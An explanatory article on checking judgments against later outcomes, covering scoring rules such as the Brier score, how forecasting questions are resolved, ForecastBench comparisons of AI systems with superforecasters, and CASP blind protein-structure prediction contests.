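# Using Future Outcomes to Evaluate Judgments

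## How a later outcome is used to check a judgment

To evaluate a judgment by its outcome, someone writes down a diagnosis, prediction or hypothesis before anyone knows the answer, then compares it with what happened. Doctors, structural biologists and weather forecasters all do this. Here "judgment" means any claim recorded in advance, whether it comes from a person, a statistical formula or an AI system, and "outcome" means the later event or measurement used to check it.

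The method exists because experts make many judgments that no one can check against a trusted answer at the time. A teacher can check a pupil's sum against an answer key, but when a radiologist calls a shadow on a scan harmless, neither she nor anyone checking her work that afternoon has such a key.

Asking more experts instead of waiting for the outcome measures agreement rather than accuracy. Suppose ten radiologists trained on the same textbook, which wrongly describes one kind of early tumour as benign. All ten will call such a tumour harmless when they see it on a scan, and an eleventh with the same training will add nothing. A second reader does help with mistakes that experts make independently, such as a lapse of attention at the end of a shift. But no number of readers removes an error they all share, and the agreement rate is the same whether the shared view is right or wrong. Whether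 the patient has a growing tumour two years later doesn't depend on the textbook, so that outcome can reveal the shared error.

### Three examples

In medicine, the judgment is often an estimate of risk. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for appraising studies of medical prediction models, mentions QR4, which estimates a person's probability of a cardiovascular event within the next ten years. A doctor who enters a patient's details today might get an estimate of 12%. The outcome is whether the patient has such an event within ten years of that date.

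Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into a three-dimensional shape. A research group can predict the shape from the amino acid sequence while a laboratory is still measuring it, for instance by X-ray crystallography. Once the laboratory has the structure, typically months later, researchers can overlay it on the predicted one and measure the distances between corresponding atoms to see how accurate the prediction was.

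Weather forecasts have the shortest wait for an outcome. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) describes experimental forecasts in which US Weather Bureau staff estimated the probability of rain or snow during a six-hour period, so the outcome was known by the end of that period.

### The procedure

The same five steps underlie all three cases.

1. Record the judgment. The record needs a date and a form that allows scoring: "0.7" will do, "quite likely" will not, since its author can claim afterwards to have meant almost anything. It must also rest only on what was available at the time. Moons and colleagues ask of every medical model whether its inputs would have been to hand at the moment of intended use, because a model that draws on a later laboratory result is partly reading the answer.

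2. Fix the horizon and the rule for reading the outcome. The horizon is the time after the judgment at which the evaluator reads its outcome. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a checklist for reporting studies of prediction models, ask researchers to define both the outcome and the horizon, and to explain how and when they assessed it. For a ten-year cardiovascular risk, somebody has to settle whether a minor stroke counts. Settling it after the results are in leaves room to choose the definition that flatters the judgment.

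3. Wait. Things happen during the wait, and they bear on what the outcome means. If a scan looks clear in January and a tumour turns up two years later, the radiologist may have missed it, or it may have started growing in the meantime. A treatment given in between can remove a disease that was really there. For this reason Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2003), in *Towards Complete and Accurate Reporting of Studies of Diagnostic Accuracy*, ask authors to report the interval between a test and its check, along with any treatment during it.

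4. Establish the outcome without knowledge of the judgment. A pathologist who knows that the radiologist suspected cancer may look harder at the tissue, or call a borderline sample malignant, and the judgment then helps to produce its own confirmation. All three medical guidelines raise this point. It matters most where the outcome takes interpretation: whether a patient died is rarely in dispute, while the cause of death often is.

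5. Score. The evaluator compares judgment with outcome by a formula chosen beforehand, and averages over many cases.

### Deciding what the right answer was

Step four assumes that somebody can find out what was true. Diagnostic researchers do this with a reference standard, which Bossuyt and colleagues define as the best available method for establishing whether the patient has the condition. It may be one test or a combination of several, and it may include following patients over time to see what develops. The term also applies to the other examples, where the reference standard for a predicted protein is the structure measured in the laboratory, and the one for a rain forecast is a rain gauge.

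Even the best available reference standard can be wrong. Bossuyt and colleagues define a test's accuracy as the agreement between its results and the reference standard, so when the standard is wrong, a correct judgment counts as a mistake. Suppose 100 patients all have a tumour and a biopsy misses five of them. A radiologist who identified every tumour would score 95%. If the reference standard is a panel of experts who look at the same scan, the study measures whether the radiologist agrees with other experts, even if the result is called accuracy. A later outcome improves on the panel only to the extent that it adds information nobody had at the time of the judgment.

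### Scoring a probability

A yes-or-no judgment is either right or wrong. Probabilities need more care, because a forecast of 0.7 is compatible with both results. Brier, a meteorologist, proposed the measure that now bears his name. In its usual modern form the Brier score of one forecast is

$$(p-y)^2,$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for a set of forecasts is the average. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who says 0.5 every time gets 0.25.

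Say a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and only the first happens. The outcomes are 1, 0 and 0, and the score is

$$\frac{(0.9-1)^2+(0.6-0)^2+(0.2-0)^2}{3}=\frac{0.01+0.36+0.04}{3}\approx 0.137.$$

Most of that comes from the middle forecast, which leaned the wrong way.

Brier squared the difference because he wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to distort their forecasts. He noted that forecasters often find it easier to work out how different forecasts would affect their score than to work out the weather, and so end up "playing the system".

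The squared difference has this property, and the proof takes two lines. Let $q$ be the probability that the forecaster believes and $p$ the one she states. By her own lights the event happens with probability $q$, so her expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2 = p^2-2pq+q$$
$$= (p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The second term does not contain $p$, so what she states does not affect it. The first term is zero when $p=q$ and positive otherwise, so her expected score is lowest when she states what she believes.

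Scoring by the plain difference, $|p-y|$, can reward a forecaster for claiming more certainty than she has. If she believes 0.6 and states 0.6, she expects a penalty of $0.6\times0.4+0.4\times0.6=0.48$. If she states 1 instead, she expects 0.4. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration raises her expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.4.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if any other statement gives a worse expected score. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of the general idea in 1956. Besides the Brier score, the other common strictly proper rule is the logarithmic score, $-\log$ of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Waghmare and Ziegel mention two large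 public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open, which uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, which uses the logarithmic score.

The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both proper rules, so they reward honesty, but they can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that this disagreement can persist even with unlimited data. For example, if ten events all happen, a forecaster who gave nine of them probability 1 and the tenth 0.001 has a Brier score of 0.10, while one who gave all ten 0.6 has a score of 0.16. Lower scores are better, so the Brier score favours the first forecaster. The logarithmic score (with natural logarithms) favours the second, 0.51 to 0.69, because it penalises near-certainty in the wrong direction very heavily. Which ranking is right depends on how much harm a confident error does in the use at hand, which can't be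 determined mathematically.

A score also means little without something to compare it with. Brier used ten actual rain forecasts as an example. They scored 0.19 on his scale, which runs from 0 to 2 because it adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain". That is 0.095 on the scale used here. It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who knew that frequency in advance but couldn't tell one occasion from another would have said 0.3 every time and scored 0.21, compared with 0.095 for the actual forecasts. So the actual forecasts carried a good deal of information about which occasions would be wet, at least in this small sample.

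The comparison is essential for rarer events. If a disease strikes one person in a hundred, anybody who says "1%" about everyone gets a Brier score of about 0.01, which looks excellent but requires no medical knowledge. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) warns that scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same cases. A forecaster with a worse score may have taken on harder questions. Meteorologists try to correct for difficulty with skill scores, which rescale a result so that a reference forecast gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. But Gneiting and Raftery explain that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, though with the Brier version, forecasters gain less from reporting something other than their true beliefs as the number of independent forecasts grows.

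### Calibration and discrimination

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, which evaluators usually want to measure separately. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 0.7, the event happens about 70% of the time. Collins and colleagues recommend checking calibration with a plot of observed against estimated values. Discrimination is the ability to give higher risks to the cases in which the event occurs. Evaluators usually measure it with the c statistic. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the probability that a randomly chosen person who had the event received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting half. The c statistic is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

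A model can be well calibrated but rank patients poorly, or the reverse. Suppose ten of 100 patients will fall ill. A model that gives everyone a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated across the group but doesn't help a doctor choose whom to treat. A second model gives a 2% risk to the ten who will fall ill and 1% to everyone else. It ranks the patients perfectly, with a c statistic of 1, but a doctor who trusted its estimates would send all ten home. The first model has a slightly better Brier score (0.090 versus 0.096, where lower is better), even though it doesn't distinguish between patients.

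That result is more reasonable than it looks, because the second model's numbers are bad as probabilities. An analyst with enough outcomes could correct them by mapping 2% to something near 100%. The first model can't be corrected this way because it doesn't distinguish between patients. The Brier scores alone don't show this difference, which is a good reason to report calibration and discrimination alongside any single figure.

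### What the method needs

Four conditions have to hold before a score from this procedure says much about the quality of the judgments.

Checking a judgment against an outcome means waiting for that outcome. Ten-year risks take ten years to check, and if a study stops after six, most patients will have had no event yet. Statisticians call their records censored, meaning that any event would come after the last observation. Counting these patients as healthy for the full ten years would make the model's predicted risks look too high.

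Evaluators also need to record the outcome for everyone the judgments covered. Suppose 100 people in a study have a disease, a test detects 80 of them, and doctors send only patients with a positive result for biopsy, the reference standard. The 20 missed cases are never confirmed, so the test's detection rate among confirmed cases is 100%, when its true rate is 80%. Bossuyt and colleagues want authors to report how many participants did not undergo the reference standard and why, preferably in a flow diagram, so that readers can spot gaps like this.

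The judgment must also not have changed the outcome. A rain forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, and a protein folds the same way whatever anyone predicted. But QR4 is meant to help decide whether people should take drugs or change how they live, so a patient with a high risk estimate may get treatment and never have a heart attack. The estimate then looks wrong, though it may have been right about what would have happened without treatment.

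Lastly, there must be enough outcomes to average out luck. In the worked example above, the event given a probability of 0.6 did not happen, and the score was 0.137. Had it happened, the same forecasts would have scored 0.07, about half as much. With three hundred events instead of three, that one outcome would have changed the score by less than 0.001.

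## Forecasting questions and how they are resolved

A rain gauge can settle a rain forecast, but before anyone can forecast politics, epidemics or technology, somebody has to write a question with a definite answer. Thousands of these questions appear on forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, where people post probabilities, and on prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract's price serves as a probability, so if a contract pays $1 and trades at 36 cents, the market's forecast is about 36%.

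### From draft to resolution

The blog post *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) contrasts two draft questions. "Will 2027 be especially hot?" is the weaker one because two people looking at the same thermometer could disagree about what counts as "especially" hot. "Will NASA's GISTEMP data rank 2027 as the warmest year on record?" is better because it specifies a threshold and a resolution source, NASA's global temperature series.

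The better draft still has three problems. The contest requires answers by the end of 2027, but the December temperatures won't be available until January 2028. NASA also revises its older figures, so the writer should specify which release counts. Finally, years can tie, as 2016 and 2020 did in NASA's ranking, so the writer should specify whether a tie for first place would make 2027 "the warmest".

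The question also needs a closing date, after which the platform accepts no more forecasts. If this one stayed open until New Year's Eve, a forecaster could read eleven months of temperatures before answering. When an event could happen on any day, nobody can choose the right closing date in advance, so the platform may have to set it afterwards. Doing so removes forecasts from people who had already seen the answer in the news. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), a collection of political forecasts, therefore distinguishes three dates: when the event happened, the retroactive closing date, and when Metaculus recorded its decision.

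Metaculus resolves its own questions by applying the published criteria. If they give no usable answer, it can annul the question, so that nobody gets a score. Annulment spares forecasters an arbitrary ruling, but it also removes from the record some of the cases in which something happened that the question writer hadn't imagined, and those may well be the hardest to forecast. On a prediction market, cancelling a question also means returning money. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives this as one reason why markets rarely offer conditional questions ("if the Democrats win, will the stock market crash?"), since the market must refund every trader if the condition never comes true.

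### When the ruling turns on a word

One question for 2026 was whether the United States would enact an "AI safety federal statute or executive order". A commenter on Astral Codex Ten put the probability anywhere from 80% to 5%, depending on the judging criteria. He was mainly unsure about what would count, rather than what Congress or the president would do, so a score for his forecast would largely measure how well he had guessed how the judge would interpret the question.

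Polymarket had a well-known dispute of this kind in 2025, over whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the Ukrainian president, would wear a suit before July. The rules called for a photograph or video of him in a suit and gave a consensus of credible reporting as the resolution source, but they didn't define "suit". In late June he came to a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers, which several news organisations called a suit. Polymarket passes contested outcomes to UMA, a system in which holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on the answer, and in this case they ruled No.

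Nobody disputed what Zelenskyy had worn. A forecaster who foresaw the exact outfit and said 95% would still have received a Brier penalty of 0.90, out of a maximum of 1, because the question resolved the other way. The resolution is the reference standard for a forecast, and like a biopsy, it can wrongly count a sound judgment as an error. Careful wording makes this rarer but limits what people can ask about, since it is easier to resolve whether a number in a database will rise than whether a government has become less democratic.

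### Forecasts that change over time

Most platforms let people revise a forecast until the question closes, so the scorer must turn a series of probabilities into one number. A common method scores the forecast that stood on each day and averages over the days. Suppose a question stays open for ten days and resolves yes. A forecaster who said 0.5 for four days and 0.9 for the other six gets

$$\frac{4\times0.25+6\times0.01}{10}=0.106.$$

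Suppose a second forecaster waits until the last day and says 0.9. If the average covers only the days he had a forecast, he scores 0.01 and looks ten times better, though he took no risk while the question was hard. Counting his missing days as forecasts of 0.5 raises his score to 0.226. In the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, the forecasters who are closest to the truth for longest earn the most points, as the Hindustan Times explained in September 2026.

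The other remedy is to leave little time for updating. *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* (2024) describes a Metaculus tournament for AI systems in which each question stayed open for 24 hours and only the final forecast counted. All entrants then work from roughly the same news, but the tournament can't measure how well they update their forecasts as news arrives.

### Adjusting for difficulty

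Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are comparable only if they cover the same cases. This matters a great deal on platforms where people pick their own questions. *An IRT forecasting model* points out that a mean Brier score can rate someone as more or less expert depending on which events that person chose to forecast. To address this, it uses a method from school testing, where statisticians estimate each pupil's ability and each item's difficulty together.

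A simpler adjustment subtracts the score of a common reference, such as market prices, from each forecaster's score. Suppose Ann gets an average Brier score of 0.04 on easy questions, where the market gets 0.02, and Ben gets 0.18 on hard questions, where the market gets 0.20. Ann's raw score is far better, but she did 0.02 worse than the market and Ben did 0.02 better, so Ben is ahead after the adjustment.

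This treats a margin of 0.02 as the same achievement on every question, which may be false. If the market gives an event a 1% chance and the question resolves no, the market's penalty is 0.0001, so nobody can beat it by more than that.

### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench applies such an adjustment to compare AI systems with people who answered different questions in a different year. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *ForecastBench*, and the Forecasting Research Institute runs it. Most of the AI systems use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The human comparison group is made up of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

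A new round of 500 yes-or-no questions starts every two weeks, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and public data. One asked whether the conflict database ACLED would record more riots in the Philippines in the 30 days before 27 December 2025 than in an average 30 days of the preceding year. Software can resolve that question by comparing two numbers. The other half are market questions, which the institute takes from Metaculus, Polymarket and two other platforms. One asked whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties, including at least one death, between 2 June and 30 September 2025.

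The institute fixes the questions ten days before forecasts are due and records each market's price on that day. Entrants on the main leaderboard, the tournament leaderboard, receive this price with the question and may use any tools they like. Software checks for new resolutions every night. A new system joins the leaderboard after 50 days, because the institute found that it needed about that long to estimate performance reliably. Questions with distant deadlines contribute nothing for years. A question about whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030 can resolve early only as a yes, which distorts any tally taken before then.

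The adjustment for difficulty differs between the two halves. For a market question, difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Dataset questions have no market, so the institute estimates difficulty from the forecasters' own errors, with what statisticians call a two-way fixed effects model. In its basic form the model is

$$b_{ij}=a_i+d_j+e_{ij},$$

where $b_{ij}$ is the Brier score of forecaster $i$ on question $j$, $a_i$ belongs to the forecaster, $d_j$ is the difficulty of the question, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever remains. A question on which even good forecasters did badly gets a high $d_j$. The method needs overlap. If system A shared questions with B, and B with C, the model can compare A with C through B, but each link adds error. Bastani and his co-authors acknowledged that GPT-4.5, then the best model on the board, had no questions in common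 with the superforecasters.

After subtracting difficulty, the institute averages the results, adds back a constant so that they resemble ordinary Brier scores, and converts them to the Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, defined the index as

$$100\times\left(1-\sqrt{B}\right),$$

where $B$ is the Brier score. Perfect foresight gets 100, and saying 50% every time gets 50. The index is not a percentage of correct answers. Someone who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't has leaned the right way every time, and gets 51.

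Kučinskas and his co-authors first claimed that the index was strictly proper, like the Brier score on which it is based. A reader pointed out that on a single question the index reduces to the plain difference between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggeration. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the error but said it didn't affect the ranking.

In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and data, Dominus (2026) worked through the superforecasters' market score. Their raw Brier score on 57 resolved market questions was 0.0830. The market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173, with negative scores being better than the market's. Adding the constant, which was 0.0769 in August 2026 (the average difficulty of all the market questions), gives 0.0596, which corresponds to an index of 75.6.

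That constant changes as new questions resolve. The superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts, because the later questions were harder for the market. It is therefore a mistake to compare a system's index in one month with the superforecasters' index in another. The overall score also gives the two halves equal weight, so those 57 questions count as much as the superforecasters' 521 resolved dataset questions.

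### The claim of parity

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model review their reasoning before it gives a probability. For the first time, a system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which the institute regards as the better test of judgment.

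The claim that the forecasters were "indistinguishable" rested on one-sided tests of the hypothesis that they were equally accurate. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for systems from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind, none of them low enough to reject equal accuracy. But a test on few questions will usually fail to reject it even if a real difference exists, so these values are weak evidence that the forecasters are equally good.

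The intervals Dominus calculated for market questions are more informative. Lower adjusted scores are better, and the index figures are from August 2026.

| Forecast | Adjusted score | 95% interval | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 76.6 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 75.6 |
| Market price on the due date | 0 | | 72.3 |
| Market price shown to entrants | 0.0076 | | 70.9 |

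Cassi leads by 0.0047, but each interval is more than 0.03 wide, so the data are compatible with a modest advantage for either side. The institute similarly called the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

A week later, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing constantly improving systems with a snapshot from July 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas the company has them work in teams and revise. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had put the average at around eight forecasters per question, compared with 16 or more in a basic commercial project.

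The institute had listed the age of the baseline among its caveats and noted that the extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time. On market questions, the comparison between the two years relies on the market price. If prices became more accurate after 2024, beating them by 0.017 was easier then than in 2026, and the comparison overstates the superforecasters' skill relative to the AI systems. It understates that skill if prices became less accurate. New human forecasts on current questions would settle this. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

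The complaint about teamwork is fair if the claim is that AI equals the best that organised humans can do. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier results raised the opposite objection, that comparing a crowd's median with a single model favours the humans because the median is usually more accurate than the crowd's individual members. This objection is weaker for Cassi, which itself combines several models. A company choosing between a superforecaster team and an AI system still can't tell from this leaderboard which to choose.

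Good Judgment also suspected, with reason, that the leading systems were repackaging market prices. Bastani and his co-authors had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it received, and that it submitted the price unchanged on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus compared the institute's own baseline models with and without the price. Their median index was 51.5 without it, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it, still below the 70.9 that copying the price would have earned. The superforecasters had received prices too, and some referred to them in their written reasoning.

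Copying can't account for Cassi's score, though, because a pure copier would do no better than the market. The score could still be due to luck. Dominus tested 527 entries against the due-date price and, after correcting for the number of tests, found 442 significantly worse and none significantly better. He argued that Cassi's result didn't need this correction because the institute had named Cassi before he began, and the uncorrected p-value was 0.004. But the institute named Cassi because it was at the top of the leaderboard, and most of his data came from that same leaderboard. The leader among hundreds of entries is likely to have been lucky as well as good, so 0.004 overstates the evidence. The superforecasters' p-value of 0.017 doesn't have this problem, because they were the benchmark's human standard from the start.

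The choice of questions also limits the claim, because ForecastBench shows parity on short-range questions with a clear answer, where a market price is often available as a starting point. All the questions are yes-or-no, and those that have resolved tend to have short horizons. Good Judgment noted that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are effectively dataset questions. Astral Codex Ten reported that experts at the institute still thought AI worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

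### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup gives people and AI systems the same questions at the same time, so their results can be compared directly, without relying on results from 2024. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time. The Hindustan Times reported that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, with humans third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who hadn't been passengers on the ship MV Hondius. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot for a couple of thousand dollars and, he estimates, in less than 150 hours. It beat entries from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

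First place is good evidence that a bot can compete with active human forecasters on live questions, whose answers it couldn't have seen in training. It is weaker evidence about who forecasts best. Points accumulate over questions and days, so an entrant who skips half the questions can't win, however accurate their other forecasts are. A bot can easily answer every question and update its forecasts daily, which most people don't have time to do. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own analyses, shows how much participation affects rank. In the spring Cup, a bot that Metaculus ran came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, which put it in the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who had forecast more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group.

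Ranking forecasters also changes their incentives. Suppose two forecasters are tied before the last question and both believe the event has a 70% chance. If both say 0.7, they stay tied. If one says 0.8 and the other says 0.7, the first wins whenever the event happens, which by her own estimate is 70% of the time. Under a proper scoring rule, honesty maximizes a forecaster's expected score, but it may not maximize her chance of coming first. The Cup divides its prize money in proportion to points, which reduces the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it, since only one entrant can win.

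Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, likens such tournament results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests. The entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions run for four months at most. Luck also has a greater effect when many individuals compete, as Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* warned about its own rankings. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten bots and found the professionals ahead by a margin far too small to be statistically significant.

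## Blind prediction contests

A forecasting question has no answer until the event happens or the deadline passes. In a blind prediction contest, a laboratory may already have the answer but not have published it, and the organisers keep it from the entrants until they have submitted their predictions. This shortens the wait for an answer to weeks or months.

The best-known contest of this kind is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. John Moult of the University of Maryland and Krzysztof Fidelis of the University of California, Davis, founded it in 1994, according to the UC Davis Genome Center's *CASP and the Nobel Prize-Winning Breakthrough of AlphaFold*. Every two years, research groups predict the structures of proteins and other large molecules before the experimental structures become public.

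### How a CASP round works

Laboratories that expect to soon publish a structure offer it to CASP as a target. In its call for targets for CASP17, the 2026 round, CASP told them to keep the experimental data confidential until the prediction phase was over. That ruled out papers, preprints, conference materials and release in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of molecular structures. In return, the laboratories could co-author papers in the journal issue devoted to the round.

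The organisers then release the target's sequence. Teams that include human experts usually get two weeks to submit predictions and fully automatic servers get 72 hours, according to CASP's *Questions and Answers*. CASP planned a shorter deadline for RNA, because laboratories can solve some RNA structures quickly. A team may submit up to five predicted structures for each target and marks one as its first choice.

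Proteins often work as complexes of several chains, and a biologist may not know how many copies of each chain take part. CASP17 therefore released complexes as targets twice, first with the sequences alone and later with the number of copies. Comparing the two stages helps show whether a team got a complex wrong by miscounting the chains or by putting them in the wrong place.

Independent assessors compare the predictions with experimental results. They can't compete in the parts of the contest they assess, and entrants may not contact them directly. Assessors can add new measures, but where possible they also apply the previous round's, so that readers can see how much of an apparent improvement comes from a change of criteria (CASP, 2026).

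### Scoring a predicted structure

The standard score for a single protein chain is GDT_TS (global distance test, total score). A program overlays the predicted chain on the experimental one and counts the residues, the amino acids in the chain, that lie close to their experimental positions. It measures each residue at its alpha carbon, an atom in the backbone of the chain. "Close" has four meanings: within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å), where an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre and two bonded carbon atoms sit about 1.5 Å apart. For each cutoff the program looks for the overlay that brings the most residues within it. The score is the average of the four percentages:

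$$\text{GDT\_TS}=\frac{P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8}{4}.$$

Suppose a protein has 100 residues, and the prediction places 60 of them within 1 Å, 80 within 2 Å, 90 within 4 Å and 98 within 8 Å. Its score is

$$\frac{60+80+90+98}{4}=82.$$

A perfect prediction gets 100, and CASP's organisers have informally treated about 90 as competitive with experiment.

Root-mean-square distance between corresponding atoms would be a simpler measure, but one badly placed segment can dominate it. If a prediction is exact for 95 residues but puts a loose tail of five residues 40 Å from where it belongs, its root-mean-square distance can be nearly 9 Å. A second prediction that misplaces every residue by 3 Å, in varying directions, gets a better score of 3 Å. GDT_TS gives the first prediction 95 and the second about 50. However, GDT_TS ignores the side chains that branch off the backbone, and the fit of a drug molecule often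 depends on them, so assessors also use other measures.

CASP's *TS Analysis* converts GDT_TS into z-scores to rank teams across easy and hard targets. A team's z-score on a target is its distance from the average team, in standard deviations. Scores below −2 count as −2, which limits how much one very bad prediction can hurt a team that attempts a difficult protein. Z-scores correct for difficulty, as subtracting the market's error does on ForecastBench, but they also divide by the spread among teams. If the average on a hard target is 45 with a standard deviation of 15, a team that scores 75 gets a z-score of 2. If the average on an easy target is 92 with a standard deviation of 1, a team that scores 94 also gets a 2, though few biologists would notice the difference between 92 and 94. Because z-scores compare teams only within the same year, the winner's total doesn't show whether predictions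 have improved over time.

CASP also ranks teams separately on their first choices and on the best of their five predicted structures. The second ranking is generous, like letting a forecaster give five probabilities and scoring only the closest. A biologist without an experimental structure can't tell which of the five to use. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, the official evaluation of single-chain predictions in 2024, found that most groups were still poor at ranking their own predictions.

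### The record up to 2024

In 2018, predictors for the first time got the fold, or overall arrangement of the chain, right for most proteins. A larger improvement came at CASP14 in 2020, when AlphaFold 2, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, entered predictions for more than 100 proteins. Moult told Fortune (2020) that about two-thirds were accurate to within roughly the width of an atom, and that most of the rest were also highly accurate. The answers weren't public, and people outside the company scored the predictions. If DeepMind had reported the same figures for proteins already in the PDB, sceptics could have asked whether the system had learned the answers in training.

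Predictions of protein complexes improved greatly at CASP15 in 2022. For single chains, *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (2023) found no stand-out group, and most of the best-scoring groups had built on AlphaFold 2, so the contest was by then largely a comparison of ways to use that program.

The 2024 assessment called the prediction of single-domain folds "nearly solved" (a domain is a part of a protein that folds by itself). Collectively, the entrants missed none of the target folds. Predictions had improved very little since 2022. Errors remained in truncated sequences, in irregular stretches of the chain and in proteins that change shape when they bind to another chain.

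The organisers saw a plateau in other categories. They describe immune complexes, such as an antibody attached to its target, as a major area of failure. Predictions of how small drug-like molecules bind to proteins often fell short of experimental accuracy. For RNA and DNA, AI methods were usually no better than older ones, and both did badly unless someone had already solved a related structure. "Nearly solved" therefore fairly describes the easiest category, but it would mislead a company that applied it to designing an antibody.

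### CASP17

The organisers chose the categories of the 2026 round to focus on these failures. An undated tally by CASP (2026) lists 31 protein targets, 35 RNA targets and five that combined protein with RNA or DNA, along with 25,945 predictions from 186 groups. The results were scheduled to be published on 29 November, the day before the conference opened in Rome.

That day Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had taken several first places, including those for single chains and immune complexes. Their information came from the supercomputer centre, so these are a participant's claims about its own results. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among the candidate structures. If the claims are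 correct, they would fit the 2024 diagnosis that choosing among candidates was a weak point.

But coming first would not show that the plateau had ended, because a team can lead the immune-complex ranking with inaccurate structures if everyone else's are worse. A drug developer cares about the share of immune complexes that the best team predicted accurately enough to use. CASP also publishes many rankings, for first choices and best of five, for servers and all groups, and for each stage of the contest, so several teams can truthfully claim a first place.

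### What the design prevents, and what it doesn't

The CASP design removes some of the easiest ways to overstate accuracy. Entrants can't fit their methods to answers they haven't seen. They also can't pick the proteins their method happened to work on, and the record includes their bad submissions along with the good ones. A fair contest can still be small or unrepresentative.

A narrow win in CASP is weak evidence of a better method if it rests on only a handful of proteins. CASP obtained 1,300 targets over its first sixteen rounds, or about 80 per round, and divides each round's targets among several categories. More submissions don't make up for having few targets, because a hundred predictions of one protein still test the teams on only one protein. In CASP's tally for the 2026 round, 99 groups had submitted 721 first-choice structures for single chains, or about seven each. If the gap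 between two teams has a standard deviation of 10 GDT_TS points across targets, the average gap over seven targets has a standard error of 3.8 points. Over 80 targets, the standard error would be 1.1 points.

The targets are also limited to proteins that laboratories chose to study, managed to solve and agreed to withhold. Proteins too flexible to measure rarely appear, and they may well be hard to predict too. If organisers choose targets by importance instead, laboratories may not solve them in time to score the predictions. In spring 2020, CASP's organisers picked ten of the most challenging proteins of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, and 47 groups submitted more than 3,000 structures. When *Modeling SARS-CoV-2 proteins in the CASP-commons experiment* reported on the project, laboratories had solved only two of the ten, so nobody could score the predictions for the other eight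 against a full experimental structure.

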